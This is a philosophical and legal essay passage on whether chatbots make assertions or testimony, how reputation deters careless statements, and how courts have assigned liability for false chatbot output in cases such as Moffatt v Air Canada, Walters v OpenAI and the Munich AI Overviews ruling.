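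Several philosophers have suggested that a company speaks through its chatbot and so owes you the truth. Löhr accepts this for purchases. If you order chocolate through Amazon's assistant Alexa and get socks, Amazon owes you an apology. But he also imagines Alexa 2.0, a future assistant that takes about a year to adapt to its owner. One day it wrongly tells you that the sun is shining, and on another it fails to turn the oven on at six, so you come home to cold food. Löhr thinks you have no complaint against Amazon in either case, because Amazon's engineers couldn't predict or control what the assistant would do, and Amazon sold it as a product that makes mistakes while it learns. Amazon would be liable for a defective product if the mistakes went on for long enough, but that is different from owing you the truth about today's weather. Someone seems to owe you that, but Löhr can find nobody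 who does, and he calls this a speech act responsibility gap.

The fact that these commitments are directed supports Löhr's argument less than it first appears to, because the chocolate case shows that a company can owe something to one particular customer. The argument depends more on Amazon's lack of control over Alexa 2.0. The pharmacy's chatbot is different because it doesn't change as the customer uses it. The chain could have tested it on common questions about paracetamol, and chose to show its answers to people who were buying tablets. A complaint to the chain about this particular dose therefore seems reasonable. Löhr's gap is more plausible when someone asks a general-purpose chatbot a question that nobody could have foreseen.

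Löhr thinks the gap leaves us with a dilemma. We can broaden our notion of responsibility until some chatbots count as responsible for what they say, or deny that they speak at all and have no words for what they do. He prefers the first option. But it isn't obvious what the customer would gain if we called the chatbot responsible, unless we could also do something to it that mattered.

In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Almotahari (2025) argues that chatbots lack respect for the people they talk to, by which he means a disposition to take account of what the listener is trying to find out and to act accordingly. He argues that in a joint activity such as conversation, this kind of respect demands respect in return, because otherwise the other party is free riding. We don't owe chatbots that respect, so they can't have it for us. He concludes that they can't take part in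 cooperative speech, and therefore can't assert.

Almotahari's argument is partly a reply to Freiman and Miller, who ask why an airport announcement is an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer does, even though passengers learn the same thing from the same loudspeaker. Almotahari suggests that passengers might learn from the computer as they would from a reliable clock, which indicates the time without telling anyone anything. An employee reading out a routine gate change may not care about the passengers either, but she is capable of caring, and his argument requires only the capacity. His inference from what we owe chatbots to what they lack is weaker, because anyone who isn't sure whether a chatbot has this kind of respect for its users should be just as unsure whether they owe it any.

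### Proto-assertion, AI-testimony and fake testimony

Williams and Bayne think it is a mistake to demand a yes or no answer to whether chatbots make assertions. They think chatbots are proto-asserters, which have only some of the features of assertion or have them in a limited form. They list four serious objections to chatbot assertion: chatbots may not understand their words, may lack beliefs and intentions, may be unable to keep track of what other people think, and may not stand in the right relation to the norms of assertion. A toddler who says "zoo!" has trouble with all four, yet she is clearly on the way to asserting things, and they call her a proto-asserter too. Chatbots have a different mix of features, and come much closer than toddlers to following the norms of assertion.

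Green and Michel, whom Williams and Bayne quote, doubt that anything can be a speech act to some degree, because they consider promising, asserting and betting qualitative notions. The toddler example is a good reason to think that the abilities behind assertion do come in degrees. Being answerable for a particular claim is harder to treat as a matter of degree, since the customer either has someone she can hold to the stated dose or does not. If a toddler behind the counter had told her to take two tablets every three hours, she would blame whoever left the child there, not the child. A chatbot could therefore be an excellent proto-asserter and still leave her with nobody to hold to the claim.

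Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever's 2021 book *Making AI Intelligible* is even more accommodating. According to Williams and Bayne, Cappelen and Dever think existing theories of assertion are probably "parochial" because they build in accidental features of human communication. Cappelen and Dever predict that if philosophers abstract away from those features, they will find a notion of assertion that fits machine-learning systems. Williams and Bayne object that the book doesn't develop the new theory or show that it would be better than the old ones. The new theory might also abstract away too much. If it dropped the speaker's commitment, it could count the chatbot's sentence as an assertion, but the customer would be no better placed to complain about it.

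Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, reserves the ordinary concept of testimony for human beings and proposes a separate one for machines. AI-testimony must state a proposition or let the listener infer one. An AI must generate it and an algorithm must deliver it, with no other human directly involved. The listener must also experience it much as she would a person's testimony. A chatbot's answer about how many vaccine doses the world has administered qualifies, but a defibrillator's recorded instruction to attach the pads doesn't, and neither does a text from your brother that your phone reads aloud. Freiman thinks the people and institutions behind the system are responsible for the truth of such statements, and he leaves open how they should share that responsibility.

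His definition also has a gap, because he doesn't require the system to be reliable. He says that someone gains knowledge by AI-testimony if those conditions hold and the statement is true. Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot picked doses at random and happened to give the right one. The customer would apparently know the correct dose, although she was just lucky, like Wilma when Fred's invented story about Barney turned out to be true. Freiman could fix this by adding a reliability condition, which would make AI-testimony look much like testimonial reliabilism for machines.

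Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, thinks that users play a game of make-believe. On this view, the outputs are literally meaningless but meaningful within the game, and people can still learn about the world by playing it. Williams and Bayne object that this makes chatbots no different from calculators, except that they are better props.

In *Real and Fake Testimony*, the abstract of a talk at Oxford, Elizabeth Fricker (2023) argues that the outputs of Siri, Alexa and ChatGPT are fake testimony. They achieve what their human creators want by mimicking an intentional act of communication without being one. She had already used the term in a 2015 paper, quoted by Freiman, for automated phone messages and train announcements that sound like a live person making statements.

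Fricker's view leaves room for listeners to learn from fake testimony. In the 2015 paper she held that a passenger who discovers that an announcement is automated may still have a good basis for believing it, and in her talk she treats it as a further question whether chatbots differ from people in how they can spread information. She and Freiman both deny that the machine is a responsible speaker, and both allow that people can form well-founded beliefs from what it produces. They differ over the machine's resemblance to a person, which Freiman builds into his definition and Fricker treats as mimicry.

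Fricker's term is useful because it warns listeners about that resemblance. A customer who reads a sentence that sounds like a pharmacist's advice may assume that somebody is answerable for it, as somebody usually is when people talk like that. The assumption is fairly safe for a recorded train announcement, since a person chose the words and the railway knows what they are. But nobody at the pharmacy chain had chosen or read the sentence about paracetamol before it appeared on the customer's screen.

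## Reputation

The pharmacist's bad advice will probably damage his reputation. Reputation is partly a record that listeners can check before they believe someone, and partly something the speaker fears losing.

A source's track record is separate from its incentive to protect its reputation. A racehorse has a record that people study before they bet, but it would run no differently if nobody had kept one. By contrast, a traveller in a village pharmacy knows nothing about the pharmacist's past advice, but she can see that he works among his regular customers and would lose a good deal if they heard that he gave out dangerous doses.

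A chatbot can have a record too, since testers publish scores and users share complaints. How well that record predicts its next answer is a separate question from whether anyone fears damaging the record. If Butlin and Viebahn are right that models have no interests, the model itself has no such fear.

### Staking a name on a claim

Several psychologists think that a speaker's fear of losing her reputation makes it reasonable to listen to a confident stranger. Mahr and Csibra (2021), in *The effect of source claims on statement believability and speaker accountability*, compare a speaker's commitment to a bet on the truth of what she says. Pozzi and Mazzarella (2023), in *Speaker trustworthiness*, write that committed speakers "put their reputation at risk", where reputation means a track record as an informant.

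To see how the bet informs a listener, suppose that being believed is worth 20 to the pharmacist, in whatever units he cares about. Customers trace half of his mistakes back to him, and he loses trust worth 1,000 for each one they trace. If his chance of being wrong is q, a flat statement gains him 20 and loses him q × 0.5 × 1,000 on average, so it is worth making only if q is below 4%. When he is less sure than that, he does better to say "I think it's every three hours, but let me look it up", assuming that he loses nothing by hedging. A customer who understands his position can infer from a flat statement that he puts his chance of error below 4%, even if she has never met him.

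If customers traced only one mistake in a hundred, the average loss would be q × 10, which can never reach 20. He would then gain by sounding sure of things he knew to be false, and she could learn nothing from his confidence. A chatbot with nothing to lose incurs no loss however many mistakes users trace, so its confident wording can't work as a bet. Training might still make that wording a good guide to accuracy in some other way.

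Having a reputation at stake deters a speaker only from errors he suspects he might be making. A pharmacist who misremembers a dose but feels sure of it would willingly risk his reputation on it.

### What listeners do to confident speakers who were wrong

The bet also depends on listeners withdrawing their trust. *Confidence as an expression of commitment* (Vullioud, Clément and colleagues, 2017) tested whether they do in three experiments. Participants received the same advice from two advisers, one confident and one unsure, and were more likely to follow the confident one. When the advice turned out to be misguided, they came to trust the unsure adviser more than the confident one.

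In the third of those experiments and in a fourth, participants chose either between advisers who differed in confidence or between advisers who differed in competence. They followed the more confident or more competent adviser, and the advice turned out to be bad. Trust fell further in the adviser chosen for confidence. Vullioud and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that an adviser who persuades people by sounding confident has staked more on being right. If the same holds for chatbots, users who consult one because they think it knows a lot may forgive its mistakes more readily than those of a stranger who merely sounded confident.

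Listeners also consider whether a speaker's confidence was justified. Pozzi and Mazzarella imagine a witness who confidently identifies a man as a passenger in a car, when the passenger was actually his identical twin. In their first experiment, strong evidence restored the trustworthiness of a confident speaker who turned out to be wrong. In their second, weak evidence damaged the trustworthiness of a confident speaker who turned out to be right. Penalising people this way makes sense if the aim is to encourage care. A pharmacist who read the wrong dose from a misprinted reference book would be penalised less than one who hadn't looked it up.

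Overconfidence may also damage speakers' reputations more when they express it in words. In *Verbal Versus Nonverbal Overconfidence*, Tenney, Meikle, Hunsaker and colleagues (2019) propose that this damage depends on whether the confidence is verbal or nonverbal. According to Pozzi and Mazzarella, listeners treat gestures and posture as less of a commitment because they are vaguer. A text chatbot has only words, so it expresses overconfidence in the form that people hold against each other most.

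The penalty for overconfidence isn't always large enough. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, participants took advice from advisers of varying confidence and discounted the overconfident ones, but much less than they should have. Still, trust tends to fall faster than it rises. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* describes an experiment by Yaniv and Kleinberger in which some advisers went from accurate to average and others from inaccurate to average. Participants' reliance on the first group fell by more than their reliance on the second group rose. The same paper describes work by Yu and colleagues, who found that trust in automated systems also fell more after a failure than it grew after a success. A machine can therefore lose its reputation quickly, whether or not the loss matters to it.

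### Belief and blame

Mahr and Csibra asked whether people believe a speaker more when they would also blame that speaker more for being wrong. In their first experiment, 427 participants read short scenes online. In one scene, you are a Boston Celtics fan who missed a game against the Lakers, and you ask your brothers how it went. David tells you that the Lakers won 105 to 92, and Carl tells you that they won by two points. Each brother says "I saw that" or "Somebody told me that", or gives no source. Participants rated how much they believed each brother on a scale from 1 to 6. They then learned that the Celtics had won, and rated how much they blamed each brother for misleading them.

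Participants believed speakers who claimed to have seen the event more than speakers who cited hearsay, by 1.75 points, and also blamed them more, by 1.57 points. They treated speakers who gave no source almost the same way, with gaps of 1.73 and 1.54 points over hearsay. When neither speaker gave a source, the one whom participants believed more also got more of the blame. This link was weak (regression coefficient 0.13), but it was stronger when one of the speakers cited hearsay (about 0.3). How likely a statement had seemed before anyone made it did not predict blame.

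A second experiment, with 183 participants, helps explain why a bare statement fares so well. After rating the speakers and doing 50 sums, participants had to recall which source each speaker had given. When they misremembered a bare statement, they recalled it as "I saw that" 86% of the time on average. People seem to hear a bare statement about an event as a claim to have been there. If they do the same with a chatbot, they will credit it with first-hand knowledge that it can't have. However, Mahr and Csibra used only claims about particular past events, so the result may not extend to general facts such as a drug's maximum dose.

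The experiments don't establish that accountability produces belief. Mahr and Csibra acknowledge that participants may instead have blamed speakers more for what the speakers had made them believe. Participants also always learned that the speaker was wrong, but a pharmacy customer may never find out, so concern for reputation may not give the pharmacist a reason to check.

### When checking pays

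Let c be what it costs the pharmacist to look up a dose, in time and trouble. Let p be the added chance of error if he doesn't look it up, d the chance that someone traces the error to him, and L the future trust he loses if they do. Skipping the check then costs him p × d × L on average, so a pharmacist who cared only about his reputation would check when

c < p × d × L.

If c = 10, p = 0.1 and L = 1,000, the two sides are equal at d = 0.1, when one error in ten gets back to him. In a village where half of all errors get back to him, d is 0.5 and the right-hand side is 50, so checking is worthwhile. At a motorway service station where customers rarely return, d might be 0.01, which makes the right-hand side 1, so checking isn't worthwhile.

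Most pharmacists would check at the service station too, because they don't want to hurt anyone. The calculation isolates what reputation adds to their conscience, which depends a lot on the kind of mistake. A dose that puts someone in hospital is fairly easy to trace to the pharmacist, but a customer who is told to take too little just has a headache for longer and probably doesn't blame the pharmacist.

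For a model with no interests, L is zero, so reputation alone never makes a check worthwhile. But L is not zero for the provider or the pharmacy chain, and a company can spread the cost of a check over many answers.

Suppose that customers trace only one in a hundred of the chatbot's errors, as at the service station, and the other numbers stay the same. If the chain had to pay 10 to check each answer, it would save an average of 1 per answer and so lose 9. But suppose that one of its pharmacists looks up the paracetamol limit, engineers correct the chatbot, and the next million customers who ask get the right dose. The chain then pays 10 once and avoids an average loss of 1 on each of a million answers. Even if the correction cost 100,000, it would save ten times that amount.

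L may be too high here, since a national chain can lose one customer's trust without much trouble. But without the correction there would be 100,000 extra wrong answers, and customers would trace 1,000 of them. A correction costing 100,000 would pay for itself if each traced error cost the chain more than 100. A thousand people with the same complaint are also more likely to reach a journalist than one person, which would make further errors easier to trace.

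This works only for questions that many people ask. If only five people ever ask about a rare combination of medicines, the chain would spend 10 on a check that saves it 5. Better training can improve the answers to rare questions too, but the company's incentive is to reduce its average error rate, not to find the particular mistake that will hurt one of those five. The village pharmacist has the same reason to check a rare question as a common one, because he stands to lose 50 either way. A company's concern for its reputation may therefore make a chatbot safer than a careless pharmacist on paracetamol, but more dangerous than a careful one on anything unusual.

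The company will also protect the qualities its customers reward. If customers return to a chatbot because it is quick and agreeable, the chatbot can earn an excellent reputation without being especially accurate. Goldman's expert witness is similar, because her reputation depends on pleasing the people who hire her.

### Which name is at stake

If the customer wants to warn other people about the chatbot, she could blame the conversation, the version of the model, the product or one of the companies.

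The conversation is the nearest thing to the speaker the user dealt with, but it ends when she closes the window, and nobody else will ever consult it. *Synergy* (2026), which describes a general-purpose AI agent (a program that carries out tasks for its user), presents lasting identity as the remedy. Without it, "every interaction starts from zero", but an agent that others can recognise over time can build a reputation.

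The model version is a better choice for holding a reputation, because it produced the sentence. But few customers know which version they are using, and the company may withdraw it before its record becomes widely known.

A product name doesn't reliably identify what earned the reputation, though most people would blame the product because that is the name they see. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, distinguishes an agent's identity (the properties and commitments attributed to it) from its editable memory and from the "versioned body" that supplies its actions and procedures. The benchmark holds the identity fixed and changes the model that does the reasoning. A company can do the same with a chatbot, so a new model inherits the trust an old one earned.

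A company can also abandon a name that has acquired a bad reputation. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) treats this as an economic problem. Whoever controls an agent can preserve its reputation for future business, or exploit it for a quick gain and re-enter the market under a new identity. If a new identity is easy enough to get, the fear of losing the old one no longer deters dishonesty.

The same problem affects the decision to check. Nobody loses more from a ruined name than it costs to replace it. If a new name, including the work of regaining people's trust, costs 50, then L falls from 1,000 to 50. Even when people trace half of all errors, p × d × L is then only 2.5, so a check costing 10 isn't worthwhile. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which bad actors run swarms of cloned or model-swapped agents to evade reputation systems. A pharmacist can't replace his name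 nearly so easily, because he would have to move to another town, and his registration would go with him.

Large companies also find it hard to shed their names, and they employ people who worry about them, so the provider is the best candidate for having a reputation that somebody fears losing. But the customer will probably blame the pharmacy chain and may not notice the provider. The provider still has a reputation with the chain, which can compare error rates before renewing the contract, but this helps the customer only if the chain makes the comparison.

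A company's reputation also depends on much more than its chatbot's answers. People may keep using a pharmacy because it is nearby and cheap, even after they stop believing its chatbot. A reputation for sound advice is a much larger part of what the pharmacist has to lose.

### Posting a model's text under one's own name

Someone can also post a model's text online as their own. *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), an essay by TsviBT on the forum LessWrong, argues against this. TsviBT wants people who assert something in public to stake some reputation on it, so that others can track how reliable they are on each subject. Most claims are hard to verify, so readers need to know whose word they are taking. A poster who turns out to be wrong can admit the mistake, but TsviBT likens one who says afterwards that the text was only chatbot output to someone who falsifies their accounts.

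TsviBT, who writes that a sentence from a language model "is said by no one, to no one, for no reason", also wants readers to be able to trace claims to their origin. Suppose David thinks people should ostracise Alice because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat. If Carol and Bob are both relying on Eve, David ought to be able to find that out. If they had both posted a chatbot's text under their own names, he would see two people staking their reputations and would not know that both claims came from one model.

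Many commenters disagreed with the essay. One pointed out that what matters about most kinds of text is how well they match the world. Another considered recent models more reliable than most people and thought the essay should have said only that people shouldn't cite dubious sources without checking them. A third objected that if we care more about the thought process than the words, ad hominem attacks become good reasoning.

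These objections are strongest where readers can check the content. One commenter compared a 2,000-digit number that disproves the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim in number theory, with a collection of Vietnam veterans' first-person accounts of human rights abuses. If a chatbot had produced both, the number would be just as valuable, because anyone with a computer could verify it, but the accounts would be worthless. The sentence about paracetamol falls between these two cases, because the customer could have checked it against the leaflet in the box but was asking so that she wouldn't have to.

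Another commenter replied that a character simulated by the model always writes the text. This doesn't help much with reputation, because a simulated pharmacist, like one in a novel, has no customers to lose.

A more useful comparison in the comments was to hiring a ghostwriter. Whoever puts their name to the text takes responsibility for words they didn't write and may not have read closely. If that is right, TsviBT's "said by no one" is too strong once a person has posted the text as their own, because their reputation now depends on it. But their record becomes misleading. Readers who admired a chatbot's paragraphs on Spanish history will credit the poster, and may then believe what the poster says about Spain in a conversation where the poster has no chatbot to help.

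LessWrong's moderators drew on the essay when they revised the site's rules. *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* (2026) requires authors to put text that a model wrote or substantially edited in a marked block headed with the model's name. Readers can then hold a false claim in the block against the model and judge the author separately. The rule doesn't cover facts that authors found with a model's help but wrote up themselves, so a wrong dose from a chatbot could still appear under an author's name, where it would damage the author's reputation.

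## Liability for false statements

A pharmacist with a ruined reputation loses customers, but that doesn't compensate someone harmed by his false statement. A court can make him pay that person's hospital bill whether or not he cares what people think of him, and it can do the same to a company.

A false statement can harm the person who believes it, as the chatbot's wrong dose of paracetamol harmed the customer, or the person it describes. If the chatbot had instead written that the pharmacist was a convicted thief, the customer would have been unharmed, but the pharmacist would have lost trade. He could have sued for defamation, the publication of a false statement that damages someone's reputation. The customer can't sue for defamation because the statement about paracetamol wasn't about anybody, so she would have to sue for negligence or over a defective product.

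### Defamation when nobody meant the statement

English courts traditionally held publishers liable for defamation regardless of what they had meant. In *Hulton v Jones* (1910), a newspaper had printed a comic sketch about a churchwarden called Artemus Jones, who was in Dieppe with a woman who was not his wife. The paper said it had invented him. A real barrister named Artemus Jones sued, and the House of Lords upheld his damages of £1,750. A company whose chatbot invents a crime and attributes it to a real person is in much the same position as that newspaper.

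An American claimant has to prove fault. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), public officials, and later other public figures, have had to prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The term does not refer to spite. Private individuals usually need to show only negligence, meaning that the publisher took less care than a reasonable publisher would.

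Liability tests based on state of mind suit newspapers, where a reporter writes a sentence and an editor reads it before publication, so a jury can ask what either of them knew. A chatbot's user is normally the first person to read a sentence it produces, so nobody at the company has any state of mind about that sentence when it first appears. A claimant has to look instead for fault in people's attitude to the whole system. People at AI companies know that models sometimes produce false statements, but it is not obvious that this makes releasing a model reckless.

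### The duty of care in giving advice

The leading English case on careless advice, *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), concerned a bank reference. An advertising agency wanted to know whether its client Easipower could pay its debts, and had its own bank ask Easipower's. Easipower's bank replied that the company was good for its ordinary business. Easipower collapsed and the agency lost about £17,000. The House of Lords decided that an adviser can owe a duty of care even without a contract, if he takes responsibility for the advice and the listener reasonably relies on it. The agency still lost, because the bank had stated in its reply that it gave the reference "without responsibility".

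The decision fits the assurance view of testimony remarkably well, because the duty comes from the adviser's acceptance of responsibility.

A pharmacist can't easily refuse responsibility for his advice, since people come to him for it and it can injure them. A court would compare him with a reasonably competent pharmacist. His sincerity doesn't help him, because a competent pharmacist knows the dose limit for paracetamol or looks it up.

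The same comparison is hard to apply to the chatbot, because nobody at the chain knew of the sentence and so nobody was careless about it. The customer would have to find carelessness further back, in how the provider trained the model or how the chain tested it. If the chain can show that it tried 1,000 questions about common medicines and corrected every wrong answer it found, a court might well decide that this was reasonable care. A customer whose question was not among the 1,000 would then get nothing, though she would probably have won against a pharmacist who gave her the same dose.

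### Whose statement it was

Courts have had little need to settle whether a chatbot itself asserts anything when deciding who is liable for its output. An early example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. A man whose grandmother had died read in an answer from the airline's chatbot that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the bereavement discount within 90 days. The answer linked to another page of the airline's website that ruled this out. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. It also saw no reason why a customer should know that one page was more accurate than another. The tribunal awarded the man C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

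The tribunal found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, but it didn't examine how the chatbot was built or tested. Its decision binds no other court. The case is still the most similar of these to the customer's, because the complainant had believed the answer himself and complained about the company that deployed the chatbot.

OpenAI defeated a defamation suit in Georgia in 2025. A journalist named Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit filed by a gun-rights foundation, and the summary falsely accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the foundation's money. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, by the law professor Eric Goldman, recounts that Riehl knew ChatGPT sometimes made things up and that its data ended before the lawsuit began. Walters sued even though Riehl had worked out within 90 minutes that the accusation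 was invented.

The judge ruled for OpenAI on several independent grounds. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output to state "actual facts". Walters also offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently. He argued that it was negligent to release a system known to invent things. The judge answered that this would be strict liability, meaning liability without fault, because no developer could then run a language model without paying for its mistakes. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), a law firm's summary, Walters's failure to show ordinary negligence meant that he could not show actual malice either, which requires clear and convincing evidence. He had also conceded that he suffered no actual loss.

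The judge measured OpenAI against other publishers, so she didn't treat the output as someone else's words. She denied only that it was a statement of fact to this particular reader. Eric Goldman thinks the case was too weak to teach us much. He also sees a problem with judging care by industry standards, because OpenAI is big enough to set them.

### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

Two Munich publishing companies sued Google over its AI Overviews, the summaries it shows with search results. When someone typed the name of the publishers' shop, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". The overview for that search began with "Yes" and described subscription traps, unanswered letters and frequent name changes. The system had confused the publishers with other firms. On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich ordered Google to stop making most of these claims, with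 a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach (LG München I, 2026).

German courts had treated search engines as indirect contributors, which have to act only once someone has pointed out an obvious violation. The Munich judges held that the overviews were Google's own content, for three reasons:

1. The overviews answered the query in new words and under new headings, and ended with advice on what to do. Google had introduced the system, and only Google could influence how it worked.
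2. The overviews made claims that none of the linked pages made. The article that they cited first didn't mention the publishers.
3. Nobody else could answer for these claims. The owners of the linked pages had never made them, so if Google had to remove only obvious violations, the publishers might have had no remedy.

The judges put most weight on the invented claims. They could order Google to stop making them even if nobody there knew about them, because German law doesn't require fault for such an order. It usually requires fault for damages, but the publishers didn't ask for any. The judges even counted the lack of a human author against Google. The accusation of dishonest business came from an algorithm, not from anyone's conviction, so Google had a weaker claim to freedom of opinion.

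Google argued that users know they shouldn't trust AI blindly and can check the links. The judges replied that a speaker doesn't escape liability just because more research would have exposed the falsehood. German courts already apply this principle to newspapers whose buyers read only the front page. The overview made sense by itself and contained no hint that it might be unreliable. The judges added that if people had to check every link, the overview would be much less useful. This is a good reply, since Google offers the overview to save people that trouble.

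The publishers' lawyers warned Google by email on 2 February, and Google answered that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address. They complained again through Google's online form, but a search on 10 February still produced a similar overview. The judges left open whether Google would have had to check the text without a complaint. The trade site PPC Land notes that the publishers lost on two points. One was an alleged link to a debt collector, which the judges didn't consider damaging enough to make Google prove it.

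The ruling was not yet final in June, when *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reported that Google would appeal. Google said in a statement that the case concerned "specific and narrow errors" (quoted in The Decoder, *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable for AI-generated search overview*).

Google can also cite LG Berlin II (2026), a ruling of 1 June 2026 in which another regional court rejected a perfume company's complaint about overviews that listed cheap imitations of its scents. The court held that Google doesn't steer the content of the overviews and only creates the technical conditions for presenting what other people have published. But this was a trade mark case, so the perfume company had to show that Google was using the brand names in its own commercial communication. The publishers in Munich did not have to show this, so the two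 rulings could both be right.

The two courts describe Google's control differently. Google decides how the system works but doesn't choose what it writes on a given occasion. Löhr thought Amazon owed nobody the truth about the weather because its engineers couldn't predict or control what Alexa 2.0 would do. The Munich judges treat control over the system as enough for liability. That is the better rule for invented claims, because only the company that controls the system can prevent them.

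In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno argues that German courts are converging on the Munich position, and cites rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm. The Berlin ruling makes this less clear, and the Frankfurt court accepted liability only in principle, since it found the overview wasn't false. The Hamm court has allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, which could settle some of these questions.

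### Starbuck and the effect of a warning

Robby Starbuck, an American activist, is suing Google in Delaware over 22 statements that he says its AI produced between August and October 2025. They include accusations of rape and a criminal conviction for assault. He had earlier sued Meta over a false claim by its chatbot but dropped the case, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck’s AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Section 230, the statute that protects American websites from liability for what their users post, is unlikely to help Google. The Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a discussion featuring the law professor Eugene Volokh, explains why it does not protect AI-generated text.

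In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Adams (2026) refused to dismiss the case on 24 July 2026. She decided very little about who counts as the speaker of a chatbot's output, because Google had assumed, for this motion only, that an AI output can be defamatory, and in Delaware a claim survives this stage if success is merely conceivable.

The parties agreed for now that Starbuck is a public figure, so he will have to prove actual malice. He will have to show that the people at Google responsible for the statements had that state of mind, because the company's collective state of mind doesn't count. His best argument is that he warned Google. He complained publicly in December 2023 and February 2024, and Google's legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the 22 statements appeared. If someone responsible for the statements read those letters,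 could have fixed the problem and did nothing, Starbuck would have the kind of evidence that Walters lacked.

A warning is more useful to a newspaper than to a chatbot's developer, because an editor who receives a complaint knows which sentence to remove. A chatbot writes new text for each question, so an engineer who hears that it has invented an assault by Starbuck cannot know that it will later invent a shooting. The engineer learns only that the system tends to falsely accuse him of crimes. A jury might well find it reckless to leave that tendency uncorrected, but it would be stretching a test meant for doubts about a particular story.

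Part of Starbuck's case rests on model testimony. Google's AI is his source for the allegations that it gave false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and that it has a deliberate, engineered bias against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Google objected that he was asking the court to believe a system he accuses of constantly getting things wrong. Adams answered that at this stage she couldn't assume it was never right. Starbuck will probably need better evidence at trial, because chatbots can make up precise figures as well as criminal records.

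### Disclaimers

Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025) reports that Walters compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who says "I don't know if this is true or not, but …". The comparison is fair, because people do pass on gossip that comes with such a preface. Riehl, however, had seen repeated warnings and knew from experience that ChatGPT invented things. The text of Google's overview contained no such warning. Adams would not yet consider Google's disclaimers, because the record did not show their wording or who had seen them. A warning therefore seems to help a company most when readers see it and take it seriously.

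A commentary from AEI, an American think tank, welcomes the Georgia ruling because it gives companies an incentive both to warn users and to reduce errors. But warnings cost almost nothing, while reducing errors is expensive. If a warning were enough to defeat a claim, companies would have no legal reason to spend money on reducing errors. Eric Goldman remarks that lawsuits of this kind would then be moot.

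In Britain, a business can't use a disclaimer to exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence. The wording that protected Easipower's bank therefore wouldn't protect the pharmacy chain from an injured customer's claim, although the customer would still have to prove that the chain had been negligent.

### When the user is the one harmed

Negligence is hard to prove for the reasons that defeated Walters, so an injured user may prefer to argue that the chatbot is a defective product, because manufacturers are often liable for defects even when they weren't negligent. American courts have been reluctant to extend this rule to information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after eating mushrooms they had picked with the help of a mushroom encyclopedia. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book aren't a product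 and that the publisher had no duty to check them. It distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, because pilots use them as technical tools.

A pharmacy chatbot's answer is text, like the encyclopedia's, but the customer used it to get a number, much as a pilot reads an altitude off a chart. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida drew a similar distinction in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit over the suicide of a boy who had used a chatbot. She let the product claims continue so far as they concerned defects in the app rather than ideas or expressions within it, but a wrong dose could be seen as either a defect or an expression.

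European courts face the same distinction. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian newspaper column that recommended applying grated horseradish to sore joints for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader left the horseradish on her ankle for about three hours and had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the newspaper wasn't a defective product, because the mistake was in the advice, not the paper and ink.

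The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, explicitly covers software and AI systems. An injured person has to prove a defect, harm and a causal link, but not carelessness. Judges can presume some of these elements when technical complexity makes them excessively hard to prove. A company that puts its name on someone else's product can count as its manufacturer, which might apply to a pharmacy chain that puts its logo on a chatbot. Companies can't exclude this liability by contract, and a warning by itself doesn't make a defective product safe.

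Whether the directive covers false information is less certain. Its preamble states that information is not a product, and that the rules shouldn't apply to the content of digital files such as e-books. The chain's lawyers would compare the recommended dose to the advice in the horseradish column. The customer's lawyers could reply that a newspaper can still work as a newspaper when it prints bad advice, but a chatbot's purpose is to produce answers. Software that regularly recommends an overdose is unsafe in a fairly ordinary sense, so the customer has the better argument, though a court could reject it.

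Even if she won, the directive would help only some victims of false statements. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and data loss, but not harm to the Munich publishers' reputation or the cost of Moffatt's air fare.

### Who has the money

A pharmacist usually has insurance, so a patient who wins in court can expect to collect. Insurance for claims over chatbots is becoming less certain. Since January 2026, Verisk, whose standard wordings many American insurers use, has offered optional clauses for general liability policies that exclude claims arising from generative AI. In July 2026, Claims Journal reported that insurers were increasingly interested in AI exclusions.

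Insurers have one reason to exclude chatbots from liability cover: their mistakes can come all at once. A thousand pharmacists make occasional mistakes at different times, so an insurer can predict the yearly cost. A faulty version of a model could give the same wrong dose in a thousand pharmacies in one week. An exclusion leaves a pharmacy chain to pay for its own mistakes, which should make a rich chain more careful. A small chain might go bankrupt, and a customer who had won her case would then get no money.

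Delaware officials unveiled a plan in July 2026 for a legal structure called the AIC, which would give corporate personhood to firms that run autonomously, according to Claims Journal. The plan may create a new kind of defendant. It would make Air Canada's idea that a chatbot is a separate legal entity look less strange, although the legal person would be the firm, not the model.

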